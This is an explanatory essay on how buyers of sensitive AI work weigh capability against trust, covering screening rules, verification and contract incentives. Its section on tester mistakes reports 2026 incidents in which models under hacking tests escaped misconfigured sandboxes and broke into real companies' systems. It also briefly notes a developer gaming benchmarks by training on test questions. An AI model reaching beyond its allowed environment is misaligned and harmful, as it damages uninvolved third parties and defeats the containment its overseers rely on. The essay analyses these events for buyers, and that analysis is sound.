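# Choosing who builds high-stakes AI when the most capable developer is not the most trusted

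## The choice between a capable developer and a trusted one

Governments and private funders sometimes need an AI system or a piece of AI research that they cannot produce themselves, so they have to rely on an outside developer (a company, laboratory or non-profit). The developer most likely to succeed may not be the one they trust most. The US Army faced a version of this problem in 1942, when it chose companies to build the plants for the atomic bomb. In AI, there are few developers to choose from, and a bad choice could cause harm that costs many times the value of the contract.

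The buyer is whoever pays for the work and chooses who does it, such as a charitable foundation that funds safety research or a defence ministry. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve* describes three American buyers, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the FBI. Their officials want to shorten the time between the release of a new frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day) and its use by analysts, soldiers and police.

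AI work is sensitive when its failure, theft or misuse would do damage far greater than the cost of the work. A model that searches software for exploitable flaws is sensitive because a thief could use it to attack hospitals or power grids. Research into keeping very capable systems under human control is sensitive because people may rely on a faulty result for years before anyone notices the fault.

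Few developers can do such work at the frontier, largely because of the cost. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) identifies compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them, as a frontier lab's main input. Its baseline scenario has installed compute doubling every six months, and a newcomer would have to catch up with that. The list of companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety controls on September 29, 2026 gives a rough count of frontier developers: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is chiefly a chip maker, so an American agency that wants a frontier model built in the United States has perhaps five candidates, even before it rules out any it doesn't trust.

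### Three meanings of trustworthiness

Capability is how likely a candidate is to deliver the technical result and how good that result would be. Trustworthiness is harder to define because buyers use the word to mean at least three things.

Trust in a developer has three parts. The first is its aims, meaning what it wants from the work and what it would do with the knowledge, money and standing that the award brings. The second is security and care, which include preventing theft and catching mistakes. A developer with good intentions can still fail at this. The third is willingness to keep serving the buyer on acceptable terms, for example after a change of owner or an instruction that the developer's staff find objectionable.

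A developer may be trustworthy in its aims, its security or its willingness to serve without being trustworthy in all three. A non-profit of twenty researchers might share the funder's purposes entirely but keep its models on a server that a competent intelligence service could enter in an afternoon. An old defence firm might have guarded buildings and cleared staff but offer less assurance about its aims, because it would carry out any lawful order and would do the same for whoever bought it next year. Aims and willingness to serve can even conflict. A developer with firm views on what its systems should never do reassures a buyer who shares those views, but it is also the developer most likely to refuse an order.

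### What the buyer cannot see

Once the buyer has decided which of these it cares about, it still has to find out how the candidates measure up, and they know more about themselves than the buyer does. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides such situations into hidden information and hidden action.

He used life insurance as his example of hidden information. Some people are more likely than others to die young, and they often know this better than the insurer does. If everyone pays the same premium, high-risk customers buy more cover and low-risk customers buy less. Hidden information about the candidate itself is called a hidden type, and economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. A buyer of AI work can face a similar problem if it offers every developer the same terms, because the developer that spends least on security can afford to quote the lowest price.

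Hidden action is conduct after the award, and the problem it causes is usually called moral hazard. Just as a patient cannot check whether a doctor is as diligent as possible, a buyer cannot easily tell whether a developer's staff ran all the safety tests they promised. Arrow pointed out that chance must also affect the outcome, because otherwise the buyer could infer the developer's conduct from it. A year without a breach doesn't show that a developer was careful, since a careless one could have been lucky.

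A developer's aims are mostly a matter of type, and its care is mostly a matter of action. Its willingness to serve doesn't fit either category very well, because the developer may not know what it will refuse to do in three years.

Observing the developer's conduct may not be enough either. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of an economics textbook, explains that a contract can only rest on information that both sides can observe and a court can verify. A contract could therefore rest on a promise to keep the model's files on machines with no internet connection, but not on a promise to put safety first.

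Buyers pay for the work under several kinds of agreement, and four of them matter most:

- A grant, in the definition that the U.S. Code's *Using grant agreements* (2017) gives for federal agencies, transfers something of value to support a public purpose, where the agency is not buying for its own use and expects no substantial part in the work.
- Under a cost-plus contract the buyer pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee.
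- Under a fixed-price contract the buyer pays a set sum and the contractor bears any overrun.
- A US "other transaction" agreement stands outside the government's standard purchasing rules, so the two sides can write its terms from scratch.

The type of contract partly determines how closely the buyer will have to monitor the work. The *FAR Overhaul*, the current version of the standard US procurement rules, makes fixed price the default. It allows agencies to reimburse costs only when they cannot define the work, or estimate its cost, well enough to set a price, which is often true of frontier research. Since an executive order of April 2026, an agency head must approve most large contracts that are not fixed-price in writing, but research and development is exempt.

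The Defense Department committed over $18 billion through other transactions in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO noted that these agreements can appeal to companies that dislike government paperwork, but warned that their flexibility can also mean less oversight of a contractor's costs. In a separate report on how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that some agencies had gone outside the standard rules to develop their more advanced AI.

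### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how capability and trust trade off. Developer A succeeds with probability 0.6 and causes a serious breach with probability 0.05. Developer B succeeds with probability 0.3 and causes a breach with probability 0.01. They charge the same, and a breach can happen whether or not the project works. Write V for the value of a success to the buyer and L for the loss from a breach. The buyer can then expect

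- from A: 0.6V − 0.05L
- from B: 0.3V − 0.01L

A is the better choice when 0.3V is greater than 0.04L, meaning that the loss from a breach (L) is less than 7.5 times the value of success (V). This holds even though A is five times as dangerous as B. If the loss is between 7.5 and 30 times the value of success, the buyer should prefer B. Above 30 times, the buyer should hire neither, because even B's small risk outweighs the benefit it is likely to deliver.

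Now suppose that A's breach probability is really 0.10. The condition becomes 0.3V greater than 0.09L, and the limit drops to about 3.3. A buyer who puts the loss at five times the value of success should now choose B instead of A.

The breach probability is the number the buyer knows least about. The buyer can test capability before awarding the contract by trying what the developer has already built, but breaches are rare, so a developer's record gives little evidence of how likely one is. A developer with a breach rate of 0.05 gets through ten comparable projects without a breach about 60 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.10 does so about 35 percent of the time. Ten projects without a breach are therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, and a young AI company is unlikely to have completed that many comparable projects.

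A buyer who finds both figures equally plausible can use their average, 0.075, which puts the limit at about 4.6. This is reasonable, though a buyer near the limit would benefit from paying for some checking first. The ratio of L to V is also a guess, since few people could say confidently whether the theft of a frontier model would cost five times what the project is worth or fifty times.

### What a rejected developer does next

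If the buyer rejects A, A may still build much the same system, because a frontier developer has other customers and investors. The calculation leaves out this possibility.

Whether rejecting A reduces the risk depends on which harm the buyer fears. It prevents A from leaking the buyer's secrets, since A never receives them. But an accident or the theft of a dangerous model can harm the buyer no matter who paid for the work. If there is an even chance that A builds the system anyway, with its breach probability still 0.05, and B would not build without the award, then choosing B carries a total risk of 0.01 plus 0.025. This is only 0.015 below the risk of choosing A, and the limit rises from 7.5 to 20. If the chance that A goes ahead is 0.8, the two risks are equal, so rejecting A halves the buyer's chance of success without reducing the risk.

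Rejection might also change how A behaves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. This is suggestive at most, because the game was stylised and a developer that loses one contract is not necessarily behind in anything. But the calculation is sensitive to A's breach probability. If rejection raised it to 0.10, a 0.4 chance that A goes ahead would be enough to eliminate the safety case for B.

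In Gan's model of three competing labs, when one lab slows to the pace that a common rule would set for all, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Still, a buyer who backs a slow and careful developer should not count on the rest of the field slowing to match.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is the closest theoretical treatment of the buyer's position on this point. It models a race in which each developer divides its compute between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and in the main version any developer can cause a disaster that hurts them all. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one likes, because that developer no longer has to worry about being overtaken and can devote compute freely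 to safety, but a small subsidy can make disaster more likely.

They also find that backing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, meaning it believes safety is more expensive, typically raises overall safety, but backing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often lowers it. When better performance makes safety harder to achieve, helping a weaker developer catch up gives both sides a reason to cut corners on safety.

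This counts against giving B a modest award if B is only slightly more careful than A. But Jensen and colleagues assume the funder can see what each developer is like, and the buyer here cannot.

### Splitting the work

A buyer who cannot decide between A and B might hire both and have each attempt the whole job. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 0.72, compared with 0.6 for A alone. The chance of at least one breach rises from 0.05 to just under 0.06. Ignoring B's fee, adding B to A is worthwhile as long as the harm from a breach is less than about 12.6 times the value of a success.

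Adding a second developer just like A would raise the chance of success further, to 0.84, but would also raise the chance of a breach to almost 0.10. This is worthwhile only if a breach is at most about five times as bad as a success is good. If a breach is more than about three times as bad, the careful B is the better second developer, despite its modest chance of success.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that the developers' failures are independent. Developers that train similar models by similar methods on the same chips will tend to fail for the same reasons, so a second contract protects against very little. One benefit not included in the figures is that the second developer's staff have the skill and a competitive motive to point out what is wrong with the first developer's work.

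The risk of leaks depends on more than the number of developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares one project to build AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) with several. Some openings for an attacker increase with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems. Others increase with the total number of employees and buildings across all projects, because each is a possible way in. A single project would probably have more to spend on its defences, but it might also attract earlier and more serious attacks. The note reaches no overall conclusion on whether having one project would make a model's weights (the numbers a thief must copy to run it) less likely to be stolen.

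All of this assumes that each developer builds the whole system. A buyer can instead give each developer one component, but then every developer must deliver. Splitting the work still adds places where a leak can occur, without the backup that duplication provides, although a thief who breaks into one developer gets only part of the system.

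## Screening candidates when checks are expensive

A buyer has to decide how much to find out about the candidates before hiring any of them. Economists call this screening. A thorough check of an AI developer could require outside experts, weeks of testing and access to the developer's staff and buildings. Few buyers can do that for every candidate, so they have to choose whom to check first and when to stop.

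### Which candidate to check first

The standard solution comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979). It imagines a searcher facing closed boxes, each holding a reward of unknown size. She pays a fee for each box she opens and can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but can keep only one reward. For a buyer of AI work, each box is a candidate, and opening it is a check that reveals what the candidate is worth.

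Weitzman gives each candidate a reservation value, z. If the buyer already had an alternative worth z, checking the candidate would exactly break even, because the cost of the check would equal the average gain over z. For a candidate that is worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and that costs c to check, this means

c = p(R − z), or z = R − c/p

The buyer checks candidates from highest z to lowest and stops once the best one found so far is worth more than the z of every unchecked candidate.

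This example uses three hypothetical candidates, unrelated to developers A and B in the earlier break-even calculation. A candidate that fails its check is worth 0.

| Candidate | Worth if it passes | Chance of passing | Cost of check | Average worth | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 0.9 | 2 | 63 | 67.8 |
| C | 200 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 150 |

The rule checks C first, then A, then B, which is the reverse of their order by average worth. If C passes, the buyer stops, because 200 is more than A's z of 90. If C fails and A passes, the buyer stops there, because 100 is more than 67.8. Only if both fail does the buyer check B. The expected result, after paying for the checks, is

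−10 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × [−5 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.9 × 70)] = 90.4

A less patient buyer might start with B, which has the best average, and hire the first candidate to pass. That yields only 67. This buyer spends 3 on checks on average, compared with 14.8, but hires B nine times in ten and usually doesn't learn whether A or C would have been better.

Most of the loss comes from stopping too early. A buyer who checks B first but then follows Weitzman's rule for the other two can expect 89.2, which is almost as good as 90.4. In this example at least, a buyer who finds a decent candidate early should worry less about the order of the checks than about whether to keep looking.

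It can make sense to start with the candidate most likely to fail, because a failure costs the buyer only the price of the check, while a success ends the search. Weitzman showed that z stays the same when the rewards below it change, as long as they remain below it, but rises when the rewards at the top are spread out. In his example, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product. One is cheaper and quicker to develop, with a higher average return and less risk. The other has a one-in-five chance of a much larger saving. The company should develop the second one first, though the advantage is tiny (56.3 compared with 55.9).

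The rule works only if the buyer can check every candidate. If the buyer in the example has time for only one check, it should check B, which yields 61. If it has time for two, it should check C and then B, not A, even though A has the second-highest z. Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't show which candidates to include when the number of checks is limited.

Weitzman also assumed that checking one candidate reveals nothing about the others. AI developers use similar methods, so a weakness found in one could be a reason to look for it in the rest. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a buyer should start with a candidate whose result is informative about the others, but he did not find a simple rule for doing so.

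### Hiring without a check, and checks that miss things

In Weitzman's model, the buyer must check a candidate before hiring it. Laura Doval, an economist who built on his model, drops that requirement, which changes the last step of the example. If C and A have both failed, the buyer has no alternative to B, so checking B would cost 2 without leading to a better choice. Hiring B unchecked raises the expected result from 90.4 to 91.2. Checking B becomes worthwhile only if the buyer has an alternative worth more than 20.

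This calculation assumes that a bad B is useless but harmless. If hiring a bad B would do damage, a check that costs 2 is worthwhile once the damage exceeds 20, because B turns out to be bad one time in ten. That threshold is less than a third of what a good B is worth. Skipping an affordable check that works is therefore hard to justify in sensitive AI work.

Real checks also miss some bad candidates. Suppose that every good candidate passes, but so does one bad candidate in ten. Then 29 percent of the C-type candidates that pass are bad, compared with about 1 percent of the B-type candidates that pass. If a bad hire does damage of 500, these mistakes cancel out the buyer's entire expected gain from C, even before the buyer pays for the check. For B, they reduce the expected gain of 63 by only 5.

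The advice to start with long shots depends on a reliable check. It works much better for capability than for aims and security, because a developer can pass an inspection and become careless within months.

### Naming a favourite

The candidates in these models make no claims about themselves, whereas real ones write proposals. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies how a buyer should use what candidates say. Every candidate wants the single award, and each knows what the buyer would gain by choosing that candidate. The buyer can pay to check a claim, which reveals the truth, but can't ask candidates to bid money. The paper's examples include a funding agency with one grant and a venture capital firm choosing between start-ups.

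If the buyer believed the highest claim, every candidate would claim to be excellent. The buyer could instead always check the candidate with the highest claim and reject that candidate if the claim is false. Lying would then be pointless, but the buyer would pay for a check every time, even when no candidate is good enough to justify the cost.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the best rule is to name a favourite and set a threshold. The buyer takes each rival's claim and subtracts the cost of checking it. If no rival passes the threshold, the favourite wins without a check. Otherwise, the buyer checks the candidate with the highest claim after subtracting the checking cost, who may be the favourite, and that candidate wins if its claim is true.

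Nobody gains by lying under this rule. A rival that exaggerates enough to win will face a check first. The favourite's claim matters only when a rival has passed the threshold, and the favourite then can't win on that claim without a check.

In an invented example, two candidates could each be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. One costs 8 to check and the other 2. Under the paper's formula, the favourite should be the candidate that costs 8 to check, and the threshold is 32. At that threshold, the buyer gets an average value of 50 either by giving the favourite the award unchecked or by checking whichever candidate has the stronger claim.

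The rival therefore has to claim more than 34 to trigger a check. About a third of the time it is worth less than that, and the buyer skips the check. The buyer can expect 63.5 after costs, compared with 61.8 from always checking the strongest claimant and 50 from choosing at random. Free and perfect information would give 66.7, so the rule achieves most of the possible gain over random choice with a third fewer checks than always checking.

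A good favourite is strong on average, predictable and expensive to check. Under Weitzman's rule, the buyer checks the unpredictable candidates first. The two results are consistent because a check is worth most when the buyer is least sure what it will find.

### What can go wrong with a favourite

When no rival passes the threshold, the favourite wins however good or bad it is. Suppose the buyer in the example has misjudged the favourite, and its true worth is somewhere between 0 and 40. In the unchecked third of cases, the buyer then gets 20 on average instead of 50. The buyer also doesn't discover its mistake before the award, because it hasn't checked the favourite.

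Buyers may be most likely to make this mistake with a supplier they already know. Ben-Porath and colleagues observe that, in practice, the default choice may be whoever has the most experience. A defence ministry that has worked with the same company for twenty years has good evidence about some things, such as whether the company's staff keep secrets, but it may have much less about whether the company can safely handle a kind of model that didn't exist two years ago.

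Under this rule, candidates also benefit from being hard to inspect. In the example, the candidate that costs 2 to check could become the favourite by raising that cost above 8. An AI developer might similarly refuse outside testers access to its most capable models or keep poor records of its safety work. Ben-Porath and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a buyer may need to change the rule where candidates can affect the cost of checking them. For example, the buyer could refuse to make a candidate the favourite if it has made itself harder to inspect than its competitors.

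In the example, a bad candidate is worth 0 to the buyer. For sensitive work, the most important change is to allow for harm, because a bad candidate might leak secrets or release a dangerous system. Suppose each candidate could be worth anything from −100 to 100. With the same checking costs, the buyer should now favour neither candidate and make no award by default, so nobody wins without a check. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their results cover this case if the buyer treats making no award as one more candidate.

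Some things about a candidate can't be checked at any price, and a developer's aims may be among them. The paper implies that the buyer should ignore unverifiable statements and rely on what it can verify, because letting such statements affect the award would invite every candidate to make them. A developer's assurance that it cares about safety should therefore count for nothing by itself, but its record of delaying risky releases could count if such a record is associated with good aims.

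Ben-Porath and colleagues assume in their main model that checks are perfectly accurate, but they show that the favoured-candidate rule still works approximately when there is a little error. When a check is pure noise, the buyer should choose the candidate with the best average. They leave open what to do between these extremes, where most checks of AI developers probably fall. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how to get people to report their own competence honestly with few checks, and also finds the problem much harder when the checks are noisy. But the favoured-candidate rule is easy to explain. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak et al., 2022), which examines the same problem for a buyer unsure of the odds, calls such rules attractive because they are simple and interpretable.

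### Checking after the award

A buyer might prefer to make the award first and check later, when it can see how the work is going. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) analyses this approach. The buyer chooses based on the candidates' claims, later learns the truth about the winner, and can punish a false claim. But the penalty takes away only part of what the winner gained, because the winner may have enjoyed the award for a while before the buyer acted, or a court may side with the winner.

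For example, the US Agency for International Development barred a vendor from future contracts after the vendor tampered with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria and made about $106,000 from the fraud.

When the penalty for exaggerating is limited, it is hard for a buyer to choose well. Suppose the buyer gives the award to the candidate that makes the highest claim. A weak candidate that tells the truth has almost no chance of winning, so it might as well exaggerate and risk the penalty. Middling candidates must then exaggerate to keep up, and eventually everyone makes the highest possible claim, leaving the buyer to choose at random.

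To keep weak candidates honest, the buyer has to leave them a reasonable chance of winning. If the penalty for lying takes half of the winner's gain, the weakest candidate must have at least half the strongest candidate's chance. When there are many candidates, the best rule is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a certain bar, add some of the others at random, and pick the winner from the shortlist by lottery.

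This puts a ceiling on what the buyer can achieve. If candidates are again worth anything from 0 to 100, their formula gives these results:

- With a penalty of 10 percent of the winner's gain, the best possible average is 51.3.
- With 50 percent it is 58.6.
- With 90 percent it is 76.0.

Choosing at random gives 50, so a small penalty is almost useless for selection. Attracting more candidates doesn't help much either. The result stops improving after two candidates with the 50 percent penalty, and after six with the 90 percent penalty. A buyer who can check candidates before the award has no such limit, because each extra candidate is another chance of finding an excellent one.

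Even these figures may be optimistic for AI contracts. A large developer with many other customers might lose only a small part of its income if one buyer barred it, and no company can pay more than it owns. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also use the later check only to encourage honesty, not to repair damage. Unlike an aid agency that can replace a tampered food basket, a government can't recover a model's weights once a foreign intelligence service has copied them.

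Checks after the award still help monitor the developer's conduct, which nobody can inspect in advance. But they are a poor substitute for finding out beforehand whether the developer is any good.

### How AI safety funders screen

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research into making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101.

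The shortlisted applicants then worked with the UK AI Security Institute on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth, a moderation board then reviewed them, and the institute funded 60. Roughly one in eight applicants reached the shortlist, and six in ten of those received a grant. The programme offers up to £1 million per grant, and the institute puts the total for the first round at over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

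The announcement gives no figure for reviewers' time, but the timetable shows roughly how quickly they had to work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gave 10 September 2025 as the deadline and 17 September as the planned date for announcing first-stage results. Unless many applications arrived early, reviewers had to read more than 100 a day.

A quick first stage like this saves a lot of work. If a first reading took one hour and a full review took twenty (both figures are invented), two stages would take 2,820 hours, compared with 16,000 for reviewing every application in full. ARIA, another British public funder, also used two stages when it looked for a single organisation to build an AI safety system.

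The method's weakness is that a good application rejected by the first readers cannot be recovered at a later stage. Feasibility was one of the criteria, and an unusual project is likely to score badly on it after a short reading. Under Weitzman's rule, the buyer would often look at such projects first. The weakness matters more for a buyer with one contract to award than for a programme with 60 grants, which can include a few risky projects among safer ones.

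Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, made its first stage even shorter. *A Call for AI Safety Research* asked for a 300-word expression of interest by 15 April 2025, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, on anything from credits for using commercial models to new research organisations. It invited experts as well as people who had barely thought about the research topics.

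A 300-word application can show whether an idea is interesting and on topic, but not whether the applicant will carry it out carefully. Relying on one is sensible when the grant pays for a few months of a researcher's time, since the worst likely outcome is a wasted grant. It makes less sense for a large award to a new organisation, where the funder would want to know much more about the people in charge.

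The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes an earlier, similarly selective set of grants, worth up to £200,000 each, for protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks. More than 300 applicants competed for 20 grants, so about one in fifteen succeeded, compared with one in thirteen in the Alignment Project.

These procedures mainly test the quality of proposals. They are not designed to test whether an applicant could protect a dangerous model from theft, which most grants for alignment research don't require. A buyer of frontier AI work would need to add security checks, as the US Army did with its wartime contractors. It would also need to vet the companies that carry out those checks.

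### When the tester makes the mistake

Developers often hire outside firms to test their models. One of these firms, the AI security company Irregular, tests how well models can hack. In 2026, models from several developers broke into the systems of real companies during its tests. Such tests should run in a closed environment, where the model can attack only targets set up for the purpose, but in these cases a mistake in the setup left the models with access to the internet.

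Meta reported that one of its models had got into another organisation's systems and blamed a "misconfiguration" by the tester, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, which relays a BBC report. Irregular replied that Anthropic had disclosed exactly the same problem a week earlier. Moon (2026) reports in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* that Google's model broke into three companies, and that the cause was also a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

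Irregular set up the environment, so it should have confirmed before each test that the model couldn't reach the internet. But the developers, its customers, knew they were handing over models good enough at hacking to be worth testing. They could have asked for proof that the environment was closed, or tried to reach the internet from it themselves. Either check should have cost far less than the test.

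Customers hire a specialist security firm because it knows more about security than most companies do, and each may be somewhat reassured that others hired it too. If every customer reasons this way, nobody checks the firm. It is unclear whether this happened at Meta or Google.

A shared contractor also weakens the protection a buyer gets from hiring two developers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular describes the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue. A buyer that hired Google and Meta so that one could make up for the other's mistakes would have been exposed to the same mistake at both.

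The incidents also show that a check can itself cause harm. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a chance that investigating a candidate causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and leaves the buyer with nothing. In the example with A, B and C, C should be checked after A if checking C carries more than about an 11 percent chance of such an accident. The real limit ought to be lower, because Weitzman counts only the searcher's own losses, and these tests harmed companies that were not involved in the work.

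After the Meta incident, Irregular said it was preparing a report on how to run such tests more safely, and Attack of the Fanboy reports that Meta promised to publish more after its investigation. Irregular told all four developers in late July, as Constantin reports, but they made separate announcements over about seven weeks, with Google's last. A buyer who compared their public records just before Google's announcement could easily have concluded that Google was the only one without a problem.

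## Fees, penalties and shares of returns

A developer that passed every check before winning the contract may still drop a safety test in the last month because it is over budget. Whether it gains by dropping the test depends mostly on the payment terms: who bears extra costs, what earns a bonus, who keeps the profits and who pays when something goes wrong.

### Who pays for an overrun

Suppose a developer agrees to do a job for £100m and it costs £120m. Under a cost-plus contract the buyer pays the extra £20m, and under a fixed-price contract the developer does. An incentive contract splits it between them. For example, the buyer might pay 60 percent of any overrun and keep 60 percent of any saving.

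McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, worked out how a government should split costs with a contractor chosen by sealed bids. The best contract is never cost-plus, may be fixed-price and is usually somewhere in between. A contractor that bears more of its own costs tries harder to limit them, but it also takes on more risk and will want to be paid for it. When the government shares the costs, firms also bid more competitively.

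Suppose two firms expect a job to cost them £90m and £100m. Under a fixed-price contract, the cheaper firm can win by bidding just under £100m, for a profit of about £10m. If the buyer instead reimburses 60 percent of costs, the firms bid for a fee to cover the rest. The expensive firm needs £40m, so the cheaper one can win by bidding slightly less. Its own share of the costs is £36m, so it makes about £4m, and the buyer pays about £94m instead of £100m. Sharing costs is the better deal for the buyer unless the weaker incentive to economise adds more than £6m to the bill.

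Reimbursing all of a firm's costs, as a pure cost-plus contract does, goes too far. The firm's costs then no longer affect its bid, so the contract goes to whichever firm accepts the lowest fee, and the winner has no reason to keep costs down.

In this model the contractor can cut only waste, but an AI developer can also cut safety work. If it drops a £1m safety test, it keeps £1m under a fixed price, £400,000 if the buyer reimburses 60 percent of costs, and nothing under cost-plus. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) cites work by Laffont and Tirole showing that concern for quality helps explain why buyers use cost-plus contracts. Du Pont took its wartime atomic contract for costs plus a fee of one dollar, so it had nothing to gain from leaving out a safeguard.

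A fixed price also makes it harder to change the plan. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a study of highway paving, found that the cost of adapting to changes after a contract is awarded had an important effect on what firms bid. Plans for a model that nobody has built before will probably change more than plans for a road, so a fixed price suits buying an existing model better than frontier research.

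### Paying for what the buyer can measure

A buyer can often measure how well a model performs but not how carefully the developer built it. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied contractors who divide their effort between a task the buyer can measure and one it can't. One of their examples is the debate about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't cover. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her rating. A developer that earns a bonus for benchmark scores could do much the same by training its model on the test questions.

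Holmstrom and Milgrom model a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. For a flat fee, the builder is happy to do a certain amount of work and will divide his time however the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, the builder spends no time on detail, because he could use those hours to earn more of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the owner should pay a flat fee with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

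Suppose an AI project is worth £100,000 times the weeks spent on performance times the weeks spent on care. For a flat fee, the developer will work 40 weeks and split them evenly, so the project is worth £40m (20 × 20 × £100,000). With a performance bonus, the developer might work 50 weeks but would spend them all on performance, so the project would be worth nothing.

This is an extreme case. When the measure is accurate, their more general formula for the best reward for an extra hour of measured work comes down to

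reward = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is what that hour is worth to the buyer, B₂ is what an hour of unmeasured care is worth, and d is the number of hours of care that the hour on performance displaces. If an hour spent on performance is worth £1,000, an hour of care is worth £1,500 and d is one half, the buyer should pay £250. If d is two thirds, the buyer should pay nothing. But some work on performance, such as building better tools for finding out why a model fails, makes care easier. In that case d is negative, and the buyer should pay more than £1,000.

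A flat fee works only if the developer will do some careful work without being rewarded for it. A developer that cares only about money would take the fee and do as little as possible. Weak incentives such as a flat fee therefore suit a developer whose aims the buyer trusts, and are unsafe to rely on when the buyer has chosen the most capable candidate despite doubts about its aims.

The buyer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A buyer could pay one developer by results to build a model and pay another organisation a flat fee to look for its faults. This has limits, because some of the care consists of choices during training that only the developer can make.

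Their model also implies that a buyer should restrict a contractor's outside work most tightly when it can't measure the contractor's performance. A commercial AI developer has its own products to sell, and its best engineers will tend to move to them if the government's project pays the same however well the work is done. A flat-fee contract should therefore specify a team that works on nothing else.

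How the buyer should pay the developer also depends on who owns the model. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit performance pay. They explain that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, and would focus too much on protecting that value without a strong reward for current sales. Similarly, a developer that keeps the model after the project has a reason to build whatever will sell best later, so the buyer has to pay well for the results it needs. If the buyer owns the model, it can pay a flat fee more safely.

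### Bidding on quality as well as price

A buyer that can verify quality can let developers compete on both quality and price through a scoring auction. The buyer publishes a formula that combines the two, and the bid with the highest score wins. The standard analysis is Yeon-Koo Che's *Design Competition Through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993).

Suppose each point on an agreed security inspection is worth £4m to the buyer. One developer offers 5 points for £50m and another offers 9 points for £62m. After subtracting the value of the security points, the first offer costs £30m and the second costs £26m. If both developers would provide the same model, the buyer should choose the second. A formula that valued each point at only £2m would put the first offer ahead by £4m.

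Che showed that a buyer that wants the best deal for itself should give quality less weight than it is worth. A high weight increases the advantage of the developer that can produce quality most cheaply, and that developer keeps part of the gain as profit. But a government that cares about the total benefit, including the developer's profit, should weight quality at its true value.

*Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) shows that a scoring auction is better than setting a minimum standard and taking the lowest price. Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that it also does better than bargaining and often comes close to the best possible method. Both results assume that the contract can specify quality, but a contract often can't specify a developer's care and judgement.

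Competition can lead to a worse outcome when nobody can verify quality. Suppose a careful developer would spend £80m on a system worth £150m to the buyer, while a careless one would spend £50m on a system worth £60m. Each candidate is equally likely to be careful or careless, and only the candidate knows which. The buyer holds an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid.

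With two bidders, a careful developer wins only if both are careful, which happens a quarter of the time. The buyer's average gain is £10m. If the buyer instead made one candidate a take-it-or-leave-it offer of £80m, either type would accept. The candidate would be careful half the time, and the average gain would be £25m. Inviting more bidders lowers the average gain. With five, a careful developer wins about 3 percent of the time, and the gain falls to about £7m.

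*Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1995) finds that auctions are often inefficient when sellers have private information about quality. Often the buyer should instead rank the candidates and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. An earlier version of the paper concluded that auctions are best in only a small class of settings. Manelli and Vincent later found that a mixture of auctions and sequential offers is sometimes best, according to *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025).

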